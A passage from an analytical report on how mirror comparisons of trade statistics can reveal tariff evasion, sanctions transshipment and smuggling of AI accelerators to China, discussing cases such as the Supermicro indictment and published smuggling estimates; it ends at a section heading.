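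The published version, *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers* (2012), estimates that exporters avoided $6.5 billion in VAT from 2002 to 2008 and attributes about two-thirds of the discrepancy to this avoidance. American importers avoided an estimated $2 billion in tariffs.

### The gap after the 2018 tariffs

Between 2018 and 2020, the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from about 3 percent to 17.5 percent. In 2020, American figures for imports from China fell below Chinese figures for exports to the United States for the first time. In the Federal Reserve note *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, Clark and Wong (2021) put the shift at $88 billion.

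Importers had a new reason to understate their purchases, but China had also lowered its VAT and raised its export rebates. These changes reduced the incentive to understate exports and made it more profitable to invent them, since a company could claim a rebate on goods it had never shipped.

To separate the two causes, Clark and Wong compared three groups of products with products that neither policy had affected much. If China's figure rises by 20 percent relative to the American one for goods with new tariffs, and by 3 percent for the comparison goods, the estimated effect of the tariffs is 17 percent. Whatever moved the comparison goods would presumably have moved the others too. They found:

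| Products | Rise in China's figure relative to the American one, beyond the comparison group |
|---|---|
| New American tariff | 17% |
| Large cut in Chinese net VAT | 13% |
| Both | 10% |

Chinese tax rules apply to exports to every destination, so China's figures should also have risen relative to those of its other trading partners, and they did. The new tariffs applied only to China, and American figures did not shift in the same way relative to other countries' figures.

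The last row of the table is awkward, because two incentives that work in the same direction should have a larger effect than one. The statistical evidence for that group is also the weakest. The dollar amounts are even less certain. Clark and Wong attribute $55 billion of the shift to tariff evasion, $12 billion to Chinese taxes and $20 billion to other causes. But applying their percentages to the 2020 imports in the two tariff groups gives only about $32 billion, and the note doesn't explain the difference.

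*Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?*, by Stan, Linsi and Mügge, found a weaker pattern. The discrepancy moved in the direction evasion would cause for 43.4 percent of products with new tariffs, but also for 36.5 percent of products without them, including lamps, containers and telephone sets. By 2022, more than 93 percent of product categories had extra tariffs, so few were left for comparison. These percentages also count all products equally, regardless of trade value. In dollars, tariffed goods accounted for much of the discrepancy, with electrical machinery and computer storage units among the largest items.

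In 2024, American statistics showed $439 billion of imports from China, while Chinese statistics showed $524 billion of exports to the United States. In *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, Clark estimated that the American figures were missing more than $100 billion of imports. But perhaps half of those imports had entered legally. Since 2016, parcels worth up to $800 could enter the United States duty-free with little paperwork. Chinese export statistics include at least some of these parcels, but American import statistics leave them out.

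This problem affects the whole method. A higher tariff gives a seller as much reason to post goods in small parcels as to forge an invoice. Both responses widen the gap, most of all where the tariff is highest. A gap that grows with the incentive therefore shows that traders responded to it, but not that they broke the law.

In February 2026, Bloomberg News' *China's $112 billion cargo gap shows record US tariff evasion* reported the gap for 2025 and suggested that as much as a quarter of China's shipments had escaped the tariffs. The headline attributes the whole gap to evasion. Small parcels may explain less of it than before, because Washington had already moved to end their exemption by early 2025. The $112 billion could also understate the shift, because the American figure was normally higher than China's before the gap opened. In 2024, the gap was $85 billion, but the change from its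 pre-2018 average was $158 billion.

The story also contains better evidence than the trade statistics. American companies had received offers to ship goods from China for as little as $0.70 per kilogram, taxes included. Since tariffs on finished goods depend on their value, nobody can honestly quote an all-inclusive price by weight. A former customs official also described how shell companies act as importers and close before investigators arrive.

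Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026) found that the United States now reports importing more from Vietnam than Vietnam reports exporting to it, the opposite of the gap with China. This is what one would expect if importers declared Chinese goods as Vietnamese to pay a lower tariff. But companies also moved the assembly of laptops and other electronics from China to Southeast Asia in the same year, so only part of the change in the trade figures is artificial.

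### Goods that disappeared on the way through Russia

Tariff evaders usually want the goods to arrive and lie only about what the goods are or what they cost. Export-ban evaders lie about where the goods are going, so the two kinds of evasion leave different traces in trade statistics.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the export of many goods to Russia. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) studied monthly exports by six-digit product. The European Union's direct exports to Russia fell sharply after March 2022, while its exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose. The early version of this work used only the exporting countries' figures, as slides by Chupilkin and colleagues show, so it found a surge in exports rather than a mirror gap.

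A later version, *The Eurasian Roundabout* by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, also described a second route. Goods from Europe to Central Asia often travel through Russia, and some of them never arrived. The exporting countries recorded these goods as exports to a country such as Kazakhstan, which didn't record them as imports.

A German machine worth €1 million shows the difference between the two routes, leaving freight aside:

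| What happens to the machine | Germany's exports to Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan's imports from Germany | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in Kazakhstan | €1 million | €1 million | 0 |
| A trader in Kazakhstan sells it on to Russia | €1 million | €1 million | 0 |
| It is unloaded in Russia on the way | €1 million | 0 | €1 million |

A mirror comparison can't detect resale through Kazakhstan, because both countries record the first leg correctly. An analyst has to look for a sudden, large rise in Kazakhstan's machine purchases instead. The rise in recorded exports also includes goods that were unloaded in Russia, but the export data don't distinguish them from the rest. Anyone who wants to know which route smugglers prefer needs both the mirror comparison and the export data.

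In the presentation *Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that exports routed through the sanctioned country may deserve special scrutiny. This narrows the search, because a missing import is more suspicious when the goods had to cross Russia by truck than when they flew directly to their destination. Even so, a late customs entry or an importer recording a different country of origin would leave the same gap in a single month.

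Most of the other evidence consists of surges in trade. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus grew too much for local demand to explain, though it calls its evidence circumstantial. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), with which *The Eurasian roundabout*'s three authors were affiliated, was more cautious about the amounts. In *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, Usov says the rerouted trade might be used to evade sanctions, but only on a limited scale. Both accounts can be right, because an amount that is large for the Kyrgyz economy may replace only a small share of what Russia used to buy from Europe.

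False labels seem to play a part here too. Javorcik (2023) noticed more trade in goods that resemble sanctioned ones. An exporter could, for example, declare a sanctioned industrial X-ray machine as an unsanctioned dental one. If the importer uses the same false label, there is no mirror gap, and the only trace is unusual growth in dental equipment trade.

No published mirror study of this trade seems to single out chips. The nearest evidence is in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*, which says that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, and that traders import Western microchips into the region as civilian goods. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia that has no customs inspections between members, so their records of trade with Russia are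 probably less reliable than their records of imports from Europe. When chips enter Central Asia openly, the exporting and importing countries' figures for that shipment should match.

### South Africa's missing gold

In July 2016, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) published a study of commodity exports from developing countries. UNCTAD announced that companies had under-reported South Africa's gold exports by $78.2 billion between 2000 and 2014. *UNCTAD should withdraw fatally flawed report*, by the South African mining industry's association, the Chamber of Mines, says the study compared South Africa's reported exports to each country with that country's reported imports from South Africa.

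In UNCTAD's comparison, South Africa appeared to export hardly any of the gold that its partners imported. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, attributed this gap, which it listed among the findings that seemed too large to be an error, to a difference in classification. Until 2011, South Africa classified most of its gold exports as monetary gold, a category meant for central bank reserves. Its partners didn't, and UNCTAD had compared only non-monetary gold.

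Suppose South Africa exports $5 billion of gold and records $4.9 billion of it as monetary. If its partners record all of it as non-monetary, a comparison of non-monetary gold trade appears to show $4.9 billion of unreported exports, even though both sides have recorded all the gold.

The Chamber of Mines commissioned a review from the consultancy Eunomix. The main argument in Eunomix's *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2016) and the coverage that followed was that the gold had never been missing from South Africa's own records. BusinessLive's *Study pokes holes in flawed Unctad gold exports report* (2016) reports that figures from the statistics office, the revenue service and the Chamber showed very similar trends. Mining Weekly's *Independent report exposes Unctad study on South Africa's gold misinvoicing as flawed* (2016) adds that South Africa didn't break down its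 gold exports by country in the UN database, which Eunomix distinguished from not reporting them at all.

UNCTAD revised its report in December 2016, lowering its figure to $57 billion, but defended its approach. It had chosen non-monetary gold because both sides reported it. tralac's *Significant discrepancies remain in commodity trading data* reproduces the defence and says that large discrepancies remained after UNCTAD combined monetary and non-monetary gold.

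This is true, but the direction of those discrepancies undermines the original claim. In most years up to 2010, South Africa's combined figure was higher than its partners' figure, whereas companies hiding exports would have made it lower. The direction reversed in 2011, when South Africa began to list all its gold as non-monetary. Such a sudden reversal is more likely to result from a change in bookkeeping than from a change in smuggling.

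Eunomix didn't explain everything either. Its first review found R19 billion of gold exports missing, and its final one put the unexplained amount at $9.8 billion, according to tralac's *Chamber of Mines releases final independent report on trade misinvoicing*. Eunomix attributed most of this to gold that other countries had sent to the Rand Refinery near Johannesburg. When the refined gold left the country, South Africa didn't count it as its own export, but the importing countries recorded it as South African. This is plausible, though the industry accused of hiding exports had paid for the analysis. The monetary gold explanation is better supported, because the Center for Global Development and the revenue service also gave it.

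UNCTAD had also reasoned that innocent errors would correct themselves over time, so a gap that persisted for years pointed to misconduct. Eunomix rejected this. A classification rule that stays in force for decades produces a gap of the same sign every year, much like a laboratory's systematic error.

### Estimates of illicit flows

The South African figure came from a wider effort to estimate how much money leaves developing countries through false invoices. Nitsch (2017) reviewed the methods in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries* and concluded that the results depend so heavily on the analysts' assumptions that believing them is largely a matter of faith.

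Changing the freight assumption alone can reverse the direction of the apparent fraud. Suppose one country reports exports of $1,000 million, and its partner reports imports of $1,080 million. An analyst who assumes that freight adds 10 percent to the value reduces the imports to $982 million and finds that exports exceed them by $18 million. If the analyst assumes 5 percent instead, the imports come to $1,029 million, and $29 million of exports seem to be missing.

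Analysts must also choose whether to let gaps in opposite directions cancel. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026) uses the absolute difference between the two countries' figures, which treats an excess and a shortfall alike. This prevents fraud in one direction from hiding fraud in the other, as happened in trade between China and the United States. But it also prevents innocent errors from cancelling. If recording differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the trade, the average absolute difference is about 16 percent even without fraud. In a cumulative SRD, which keeps the signs, such errors can cancel.

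Paz (2022), in *Measuring illicit financial flows*, responds to this criticism by trying to improve the estimate with a gravity model that allows for transport and insurance costs, and still finds widespread false invoicing. The model addresses the freight assumption, but a better estimate of freight wouldn't have solved the problem with South African gold. The Tax Justice Network's *Trade estimates* includes mirror studies in its review of the field but acknowledges the weaknesses that Nitsch and others have pointed out.

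The ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, makes a more modest case for mirror statistics, recommending that customs administrations use them to decide what to investigate. A false alarm then takes up some of an officer's time, whereas in an estimate of illicit flows it is counted in the total. Customs officers can also ask for the invoices behind a gap, which an economist who has only published totals can't do.

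Large published totals can distort that follow-up work. tralac's *Illicit flows and trade misinvoicing* notes that such estimates have often prompted national studies, which may then produce evidence against the original figures. It accepts mirror statistics as one source for these studies but not as clear evidence.

Nitsch's criticism applies mainly to estimates of totals. Fisman and Wei didn't need to know how much of the average gap had causes other than evasion, because they drew their conclusion from how the gap varied across products. They could say with some confidence that higher taxes led to more evasion, but they could estimate the total amount importers had hidden with much less confidence.

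### Conditions for an informative gap

The first condition is product detail. The importers Fisman and Wei studied moved goods between neighbouring product codes, which a total for all furniture would have concealed. But finer categories help only if both countries define them the same way. In the South African case, the error came from using the narrower category of non-monetary gold, and a broader one would have avoided most of it.

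The analyst also needs an incentive with a known rate or date, such as a tax schedule, a tariff increase or the start of sanctions. The rate or date has to come from outside the trade figures, because otherwise it is easy to find a motive for whatever gap appears. UNCTAD had no rate or date at which companies would have gained more from hiding gold. The clearest change in the gold figures came in 2011, when a new recording practice began.

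A comparison group then shows how the gap would have changed without the policy. The group can be exempt products, goods outside a tariff list, or trade with other countries. Its gap must have the same innocent causes, so a product that travels through the same hubs under similar codes is a better comparison than one that merely has no tariff. The group must also remain outside the policy, which became difficult once American tariffs covered nearly everything China sold to the United States.

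Even gaps that meet all three conditions support conclusions about groups of products rather than individual shipments. The tax studies used hundreds or thousands of product codes, so unrelated errors could average out. With a single code and a few large buyers, one late delivery could change the gap as much as the incentive does.

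## What a diverted accelerator leaves in customs records

A smuggler can get AI servers into China without lying at every border. For example, the servers may enter Malaysia with accurate papers and then leave without any. Smuggling creates a mirror gap on some routes but not others, depending on which customs offices record the journey.

Suppose a company in Taiwan sells AI servers worth $10 million to a buyer in Malaysia, and the servers end up with someone who is barred from having them under American export rules. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, excluding freight. It assumes that every record falls in the same month and that importing countries record where the goods were made.

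| What happens to the servers | Taiwan's exports | Malaysia's imports | China's imports | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer imports them into Malaysia, and they go on to China undeclared | 10 to Malaysia | 10 from Taiwan | 0 | 0 |
| They only change ships in Malaysia, and enter China undeclared | 10 to Malaysia | 0 | 0 | +10 between Taiwan and Malaysia |
| The buyer imports them into Malaysia, they leave undeclared, and an importer in China declares them | 10 to Malaysia | 10 from Taiwan | 10 from Taiwan | −10 between Taiwan and China |
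| The exporter declares another product, and the Malaysian importer declares servers | 10 to Malaysia, under another code | 10 from Taiwan, as servers | 0 | −10 for servers, +10 for the other code |
| The buyer sells them to a forbidden customer inside Malaysia | 10 to Malaysia | 10 from Taiwan | 0 | 0 |

### Where the records stop

When a buyer in Malaysia lawfully imports servers from Taiwan and someone then carries them to China undeclared, Taiwan's export record matches Malaysia's import record because the sale took place as recorded. Neither Malaysia's export records nor China's import records include the second trip, so comparing them shows no gap.

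If uranium disappears from a fuel factory after delivery, the SRD doesn't show the loss, but the next physical inventory may, as material unaccounted for (MUF). Customs services keep no such inventory of the servers inside a country, and officers don't normally return to count them once the buyer has cleared them.

Transshipment past the stated destination creates a gap, because Taiwan records an export to Malaysia that Malaysia never records as an import. The German machine unloaded in Russia on its way to Kazakhstan created the same kind of gap. But a positive gap of $10 million could equally come from servers that changed ships in Malaysia on their way to a lawful customer in Indonesia.

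If an importer in China then declares the transshipped servers, a second gap of minus $10 million appears between Taiwan and China. Together, the two gaps look the same as those from ordinary trade through a hub. The OECD's procedure might infer a re-export from them and remove both. An analyst who added up Taiwan's gaps with all its partners would see neither, because they cancel out.

An importer in China may risk more by hiding a diverted accelerator from customs than by declaring it honestly. American export rules don't bind Chinese customs officers, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, reports that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

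In that case the servers count as imports twice, in Malaysia and in China, but as an export only once. A lawful re-export would leave the same gap between Taiwan and China, but Malaysia would also record the servers leaving. It is therefore better to compare Malaysia's exports to China with the goods that China records as dispatched from Malaysia, if China publishes the country of consignment for that product. The two figures should match for a lawful re-export, while an undeclared one should leave a gap of minus $10 million.

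### Other products and other owners

A false description creates a mirror gap only if the export and import records describe the goods differently. In 2025, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that the papers listed "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu declared one consignment as computer servers, and that it went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong.

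If the importer in Singapore copied the exporter's description, the American and Singaporean figures would match. If it correctly declared the goods as GPU boards, there would be equal and opposite gaps under the codes for servers and boards.

A false description may not change the customs code, since a GPU board and a much cheaper card can both belong under 8473.30, the code for computer parts. The only sign in the statistics might then be an unusually high price per kilogram, which a mirror comparison doesn't measure.

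A false value, by contrast, can leave a gap even in the total for all products. If an exporter declares $10 million of accelerators as $1 million of adapter cards and the importer declares the full price, that gap is minus $9 million.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News. He was buying between October 2024 and May 2025, so even if every shipment had left a gap, the total would have been spread over several months and possibly several customs codes.

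Resale inside the importing country leaves no customs record because nothing crosses a border. Examples include a Malaysian company selling its servers to the local branch of a Chinese company, and dealers trading smuggled chips within China. Epoch AI uses evidence about those dealers in its estimate of the total, but that evidence comes from journalists who interviewed sellers, read contracts and saw photographs of the chips. Renting out computing power also leaves no customs record, because the accelerators stay in their declared location while the customer uses them from another country.

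### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Supermicro shipped the servers, which were often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Company-1 allegedly sent them on to China.

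The case is known for the $2.5 billion that Company-1 paid for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China, but that figure covers only the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. The real share is probably larger. Epoch AI quotes a passage from the indictment alleging that most of the servers went to China, so its model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

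Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers. Both names come from anonymous sources, and US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

If Bloomberg is right, the $510 million of servers crossed three borders: into Taiwan, into Thailand and into China. What customs recorded would depend partly on which destination the American exporter declared. The table shows two possibilities, again without freight or mark-ups. It assumes that Thailand treats the United States as the country of origin and that nobody declared the journey to China. In each cell, the exporter's figure comes first, in millions of dollars:

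| Flow | Exporter declares Taiwan, and the servers enter Taiwan | Exporter declares Thailand, and the servers only pass through Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Taiwan | 510 / 510 | 0 / 0 |
| Taiwan to Thailand | 510 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| United States to Thailand | 0 / 510 | 510 / 510 |
| Thailand to China | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

There are two gaps of $510 million if the declared destination is Taiwan, and none if it is Thailand. Both gaps come from the part of the journey that customs recorded correctly. The alleged diversion adds nothing to the gaps in either case. An investigator who followed the larger gaps would be examining Super Micro's ordinary deliveries to a customer.

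The assumption about the last leg could be wrong, since the Justice Department's summary doesn't describe the customs papers for the journey to China. If an importer in China had declared the servers as American, the United States would have a gap of minus $510 million with China.

There is some evidence that Thai customs did record the servers' arrival. Bloomberg used import records for individual companies, compiled by the platform Big Trade Data, and found that OBON's imports under the code for AI servers followed the events in the indictment closely:

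| Period | Events in the indictment | OBON's recorded imports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | Fall steeply |
| April and May 2025 | A brief pause in April, then at least $510 million of servers go to China | Climb steeply |
| August 2025 | Super Micro orders another review, and the Commerce Department asks it to stop all shipments | Had already slowed |

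The matching timing supports the identification of OBON and the idea that the servers entered Thailand openly. But Bloomberg describes the rise and fall of the imports without giving their value, so we can't tell whether Thai customs counted the whole $2.5 billion.

Records that name the importer are still more useful than a national total. Super Micro ordered its first audit after sales to Company-1 rose quickly to nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use the servers it was buying. Both warning signs came from comparing the purchases with what was known about the buyer, and neither would have shown up in a comparison of Taiwan's exports with Thailand's imports.

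Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027.

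Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the court postponed his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro. Chang's position is less clear. Bloomberg wrote in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court.

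Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that a board-led investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company released few details.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that some diversion took place. It is weaker evidence of the amount, since neither Constantin nor The Indian Express reports that he admitted to a particular sum. The $2.5 billion and $510 million remain the prosecutors' figures until the trial.

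### One order and several routes

A separate case in Taiwan shows how one order can split across the routes in the first table. *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have charged eight people over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. A Taiwanese company bought the servers after stating that it would install them in Taiwan and not export them to anyone under American sanctions. At least one of the eight, a project manager at a data-centre company, denies the charges.

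| Servers | Alleged route | Possible mirror gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Taiwan to China | None if both countries recorded the shipment |
| 50 | Taiwan to Indonesia, then China | Positive with Indonesia if the servers only passed through, none if a buyer imported them |
| 8 | Taiwan to Japan, then Hong Kong and China | The same, with Japan instead of Indonesia |
| 56 | Meant for Japan, but stopped in Taiwan | None |

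(The newspaper puts the last of three deliveries to the Taiwanese company at 60 servers, but its other figures imply 64.)

The most direct route could leave the least trace in customs records. If the exporter declared China as the destination and the importer declared the 16 servers on arrival, the two countries' figures would match, and the published totals would include the servers under the same code as ordinary ones. The newspaper describes the 50 servers that went through Indonesia as transshipped, but that description doesn't establish their customs status. Whether they left a gap depends on whether anyone filed an Indonesian import declaration.

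The investigation began with individual shipments and did not require a comparison with another country's statistics. Taiwan's coast guard came across the case while looking into smuggling. Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers by asking for an export permit for strategic high-tech goods, and according to the newspaper, false information in the permit application exposed the scheme.

### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

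In 2025, a surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia drew attention as a possible sign of diversion. Press reports described the goods as Malaysian imports, but the figures were Taiwanese export data, so they did not show a mirror gap.

The reports don't even agree on the export figure for March 2025, which they give as $1.87 billion, $1.96 billion or $2.40 billion. The highest is 28 percent above the lowest. The reports may have used different product codes, and a total for all computers is larger than one for processing units alone. A later revision or the inclusion of foreign goods that Taiwan re-exported could also explain part of the difference.

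A proper comparison would start with the latest official Taiwanese series for a stated code. Malaysia's official imports from Taiwan under the same code would go beside it, with freight removed. The choice of export figure matters a great deal. Suppose, with an invented number, that Malaysia recorded imports of $1.96 billion after the deduction of freight:

| Export figure for Taiwan | Mirror gap | Apparent meaning |
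|---|---|---|
| $1.87 billion | −$90 million | Taiwan failed to record some exports |
| $1.96 billion | 0 | The figures agree |
| $2.40 billion | +$440 million | Servers disappeared on the way |

At the $300,000 per server used in the earlier examples, $440 million would equal nearly 1,500 servers. An analyst who took the export figure from the wrong report would infer these servers from the data even though they do not exist.

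Even with the right figures, the surge would distort the comparison. If exports had doubled within a month to $1.96 billion, and the servers took three days to arrive and clear customs, the timing formula given earlier would produce a gap of about $98 million.

A close match would show that the servers had entered Malaysia. It would rule out large-scale transshipment past the stated destination under that code, unless opposite errors hid it. It would not show that the servers stayed in Malaysia. OBON's recorded imports also rose steeply in the weeks when, according to the prosecutors, Company-1's servers were going to China.

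The other explanation is that companies in Malaysia needed the servers. The country was building data centres on a large scale, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. At $300,000 per server, the three figures for March correspond to about 6,200 to 8,000 servers. If each draws 10 kilowatts, they need 62 to 80 megawatts before cooling. That is a lot for one month, but 300 megawatts of new data-centre capacity could absorb about four months of imports at this rate.

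Chinese demand could have contributed to Taiwan's exports to Malaysia without any servers moving to China. At the time, American law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent accelerators in other countries, and Bloomberg names Alibaba as one that did. A data centre in Johor with Chinese customers would raise those exports just as smuggling would, but an inspector could find its servers in Johor.

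The timing also fits a lawful explanation. Washington was about to introduce global export controls that would have required permits for AI chip sales to countries such as Thailand, though the Trump administration dropped them before they took effect. Lawful buyers who expected to need a permit had a reason to order early, and so did smugglers, so the timing doesn't help tell them apart.

Data centres probably account for most of the surge, since the quantities are plausible for a country that was building so many. But chips can be diverted even when the data centres are real. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that an on-site count of servers found tens of thousands fewer chips in the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, than the company had imported.

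The useful test for Malaysia, as for Company-1, is therefore to compare the servers that arrived with the buildings and power available to run them. A year of imports at the March rate would need roughly 750 to 960 megawatts. A large shortfall in capacity would be better evidence of diversion than a mirror gap of a few percent, although investigators would first have to rule out servers stored in a warehouse until a building is finished.

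### Lawful chips in China's import figures

Some smuggled accelerators may enter China under honest declarations and so appear in its import statistics, but they would be hard to distinguish from the large numbers of accelerators China has imported lawfully. These include Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it.

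That is more than $1 billion a month on average. If Chinese customs had recorded the entire $510 million from the Supermicro case in one month, it would have been less than half of an ordinary month's H20 imports. A change in the size of a few lawful orders could easily have hidden it.

The rules also changed several times. The United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. After Bloomberg's report on OBON, Tom's Hardware noted that exporters could by then get approval to sell the more powerful H200 to China, though no official sales had been reported. An analyst who sees a rise in Chinese imports has to know which rules applied that month and how many licensed chips had arrived.

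Licensed sales can create the same gap as smuggling. The case-by-case licensing policy for the H200 covers only exports from the United States, so a board made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States before going to China. For a licensed sale of $100 million, without freight, the records would be:

| Flow | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
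| United States to China | $100 million | 0 | +$100 million |
| Taiwan to China | 0 | $100 million | −$100 million |

China records the boards as Taiwanese, which leaves a gap of minus $100 million between Taiwan and China. Smuggled boards would leave the same gap if an importer in China declared them honestly. To distinguish smuggling from licensed trade, an analyst would have to subtract the licensed American re-exports, ideally using the licence records.

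Smuggling can increase while China's recorded imports fall. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when the H20 restrictions were in force. Suppose lawful imports of $1.1 billion a month stopped for three months, and importers accurately declared $1 billion of smuggled chips in that time. China's recorded imports would then fall by $2.3 billion.

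## Whether diversion would stand out from ordinary gaps

Nobody has counted the accelerators that reach China illegally, so any comparison with ordinary mirror gaps has to start from an estimate. The most detailed one, made by Epoch AI in April 2026, put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5, so the number of physical chips is smaller, about 466,000 in total and 280,000 in 2025 alone.

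### Two methods behind one estimate

The first method starts from chips that went missing outside China. Epoch AI listed the smuggling cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that computing capacity. Epoch AI then reduced the figure for allegations that may be wrong or overstated and increased it for undetected smuggling.

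They ran a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, but a rough calculation with middle values shows how the method works:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All alleged cases | 282,000 |
| Count three-quarters of Supermicro and half of Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| Assume that 80% of what remains is accurate | 153,000 |
| Assume that these cases are 25% of all smuggling | 612,000 |

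The simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that width comes from the detection rate used in the last step. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10 percent and 190,000 with a rate of 80 percent. The rate is largely a guess by Epoch AI, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's main text gives 80 percent as the upper end of the range, but a footnote gives 60 percent, which would raise the lower result to about 255,000.

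The second method uses the market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI also assumed that sellers handle only about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

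This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its estimate is higher than the first method's because a few very large sellers can add far more to the total than small ones can take away. The first method's estimate will be inaccurate if the detection rate is wrong, while this one will be inaccurate if sellers exaggerate their stock or if two dealers handle the same chips.

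To combine the two estimates, the researchers averaged random draws from both, giving the first method more weight. The combined interval is narrower than either original, and its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either. Averaging narrows an interval in this way only when the errors are largely independent, as a shipper's and a receiver's measurement errors should be. But these two methods rely on much of the same journalism, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

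### Other estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, working cloud companies order large quantities directly from server builders and send some on to China.

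ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 312,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China in 2025 and about 452,000 cumulatively, with a 90 percent interval from 193,500 to 1.345 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 480,000, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were B200s and similar models. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, so that one case raised it by 30 percent.

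All three intervals overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS.

No new estimate of the total seems to have appeared since April 2026. But in September, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million altogether. C4ADS counted only chips named in the available records, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

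These records also show how irregular the trade can be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025. Some records for expensive shipments lack a weight or a freight charge, or give suspiciously round values.

### From chips to dollars

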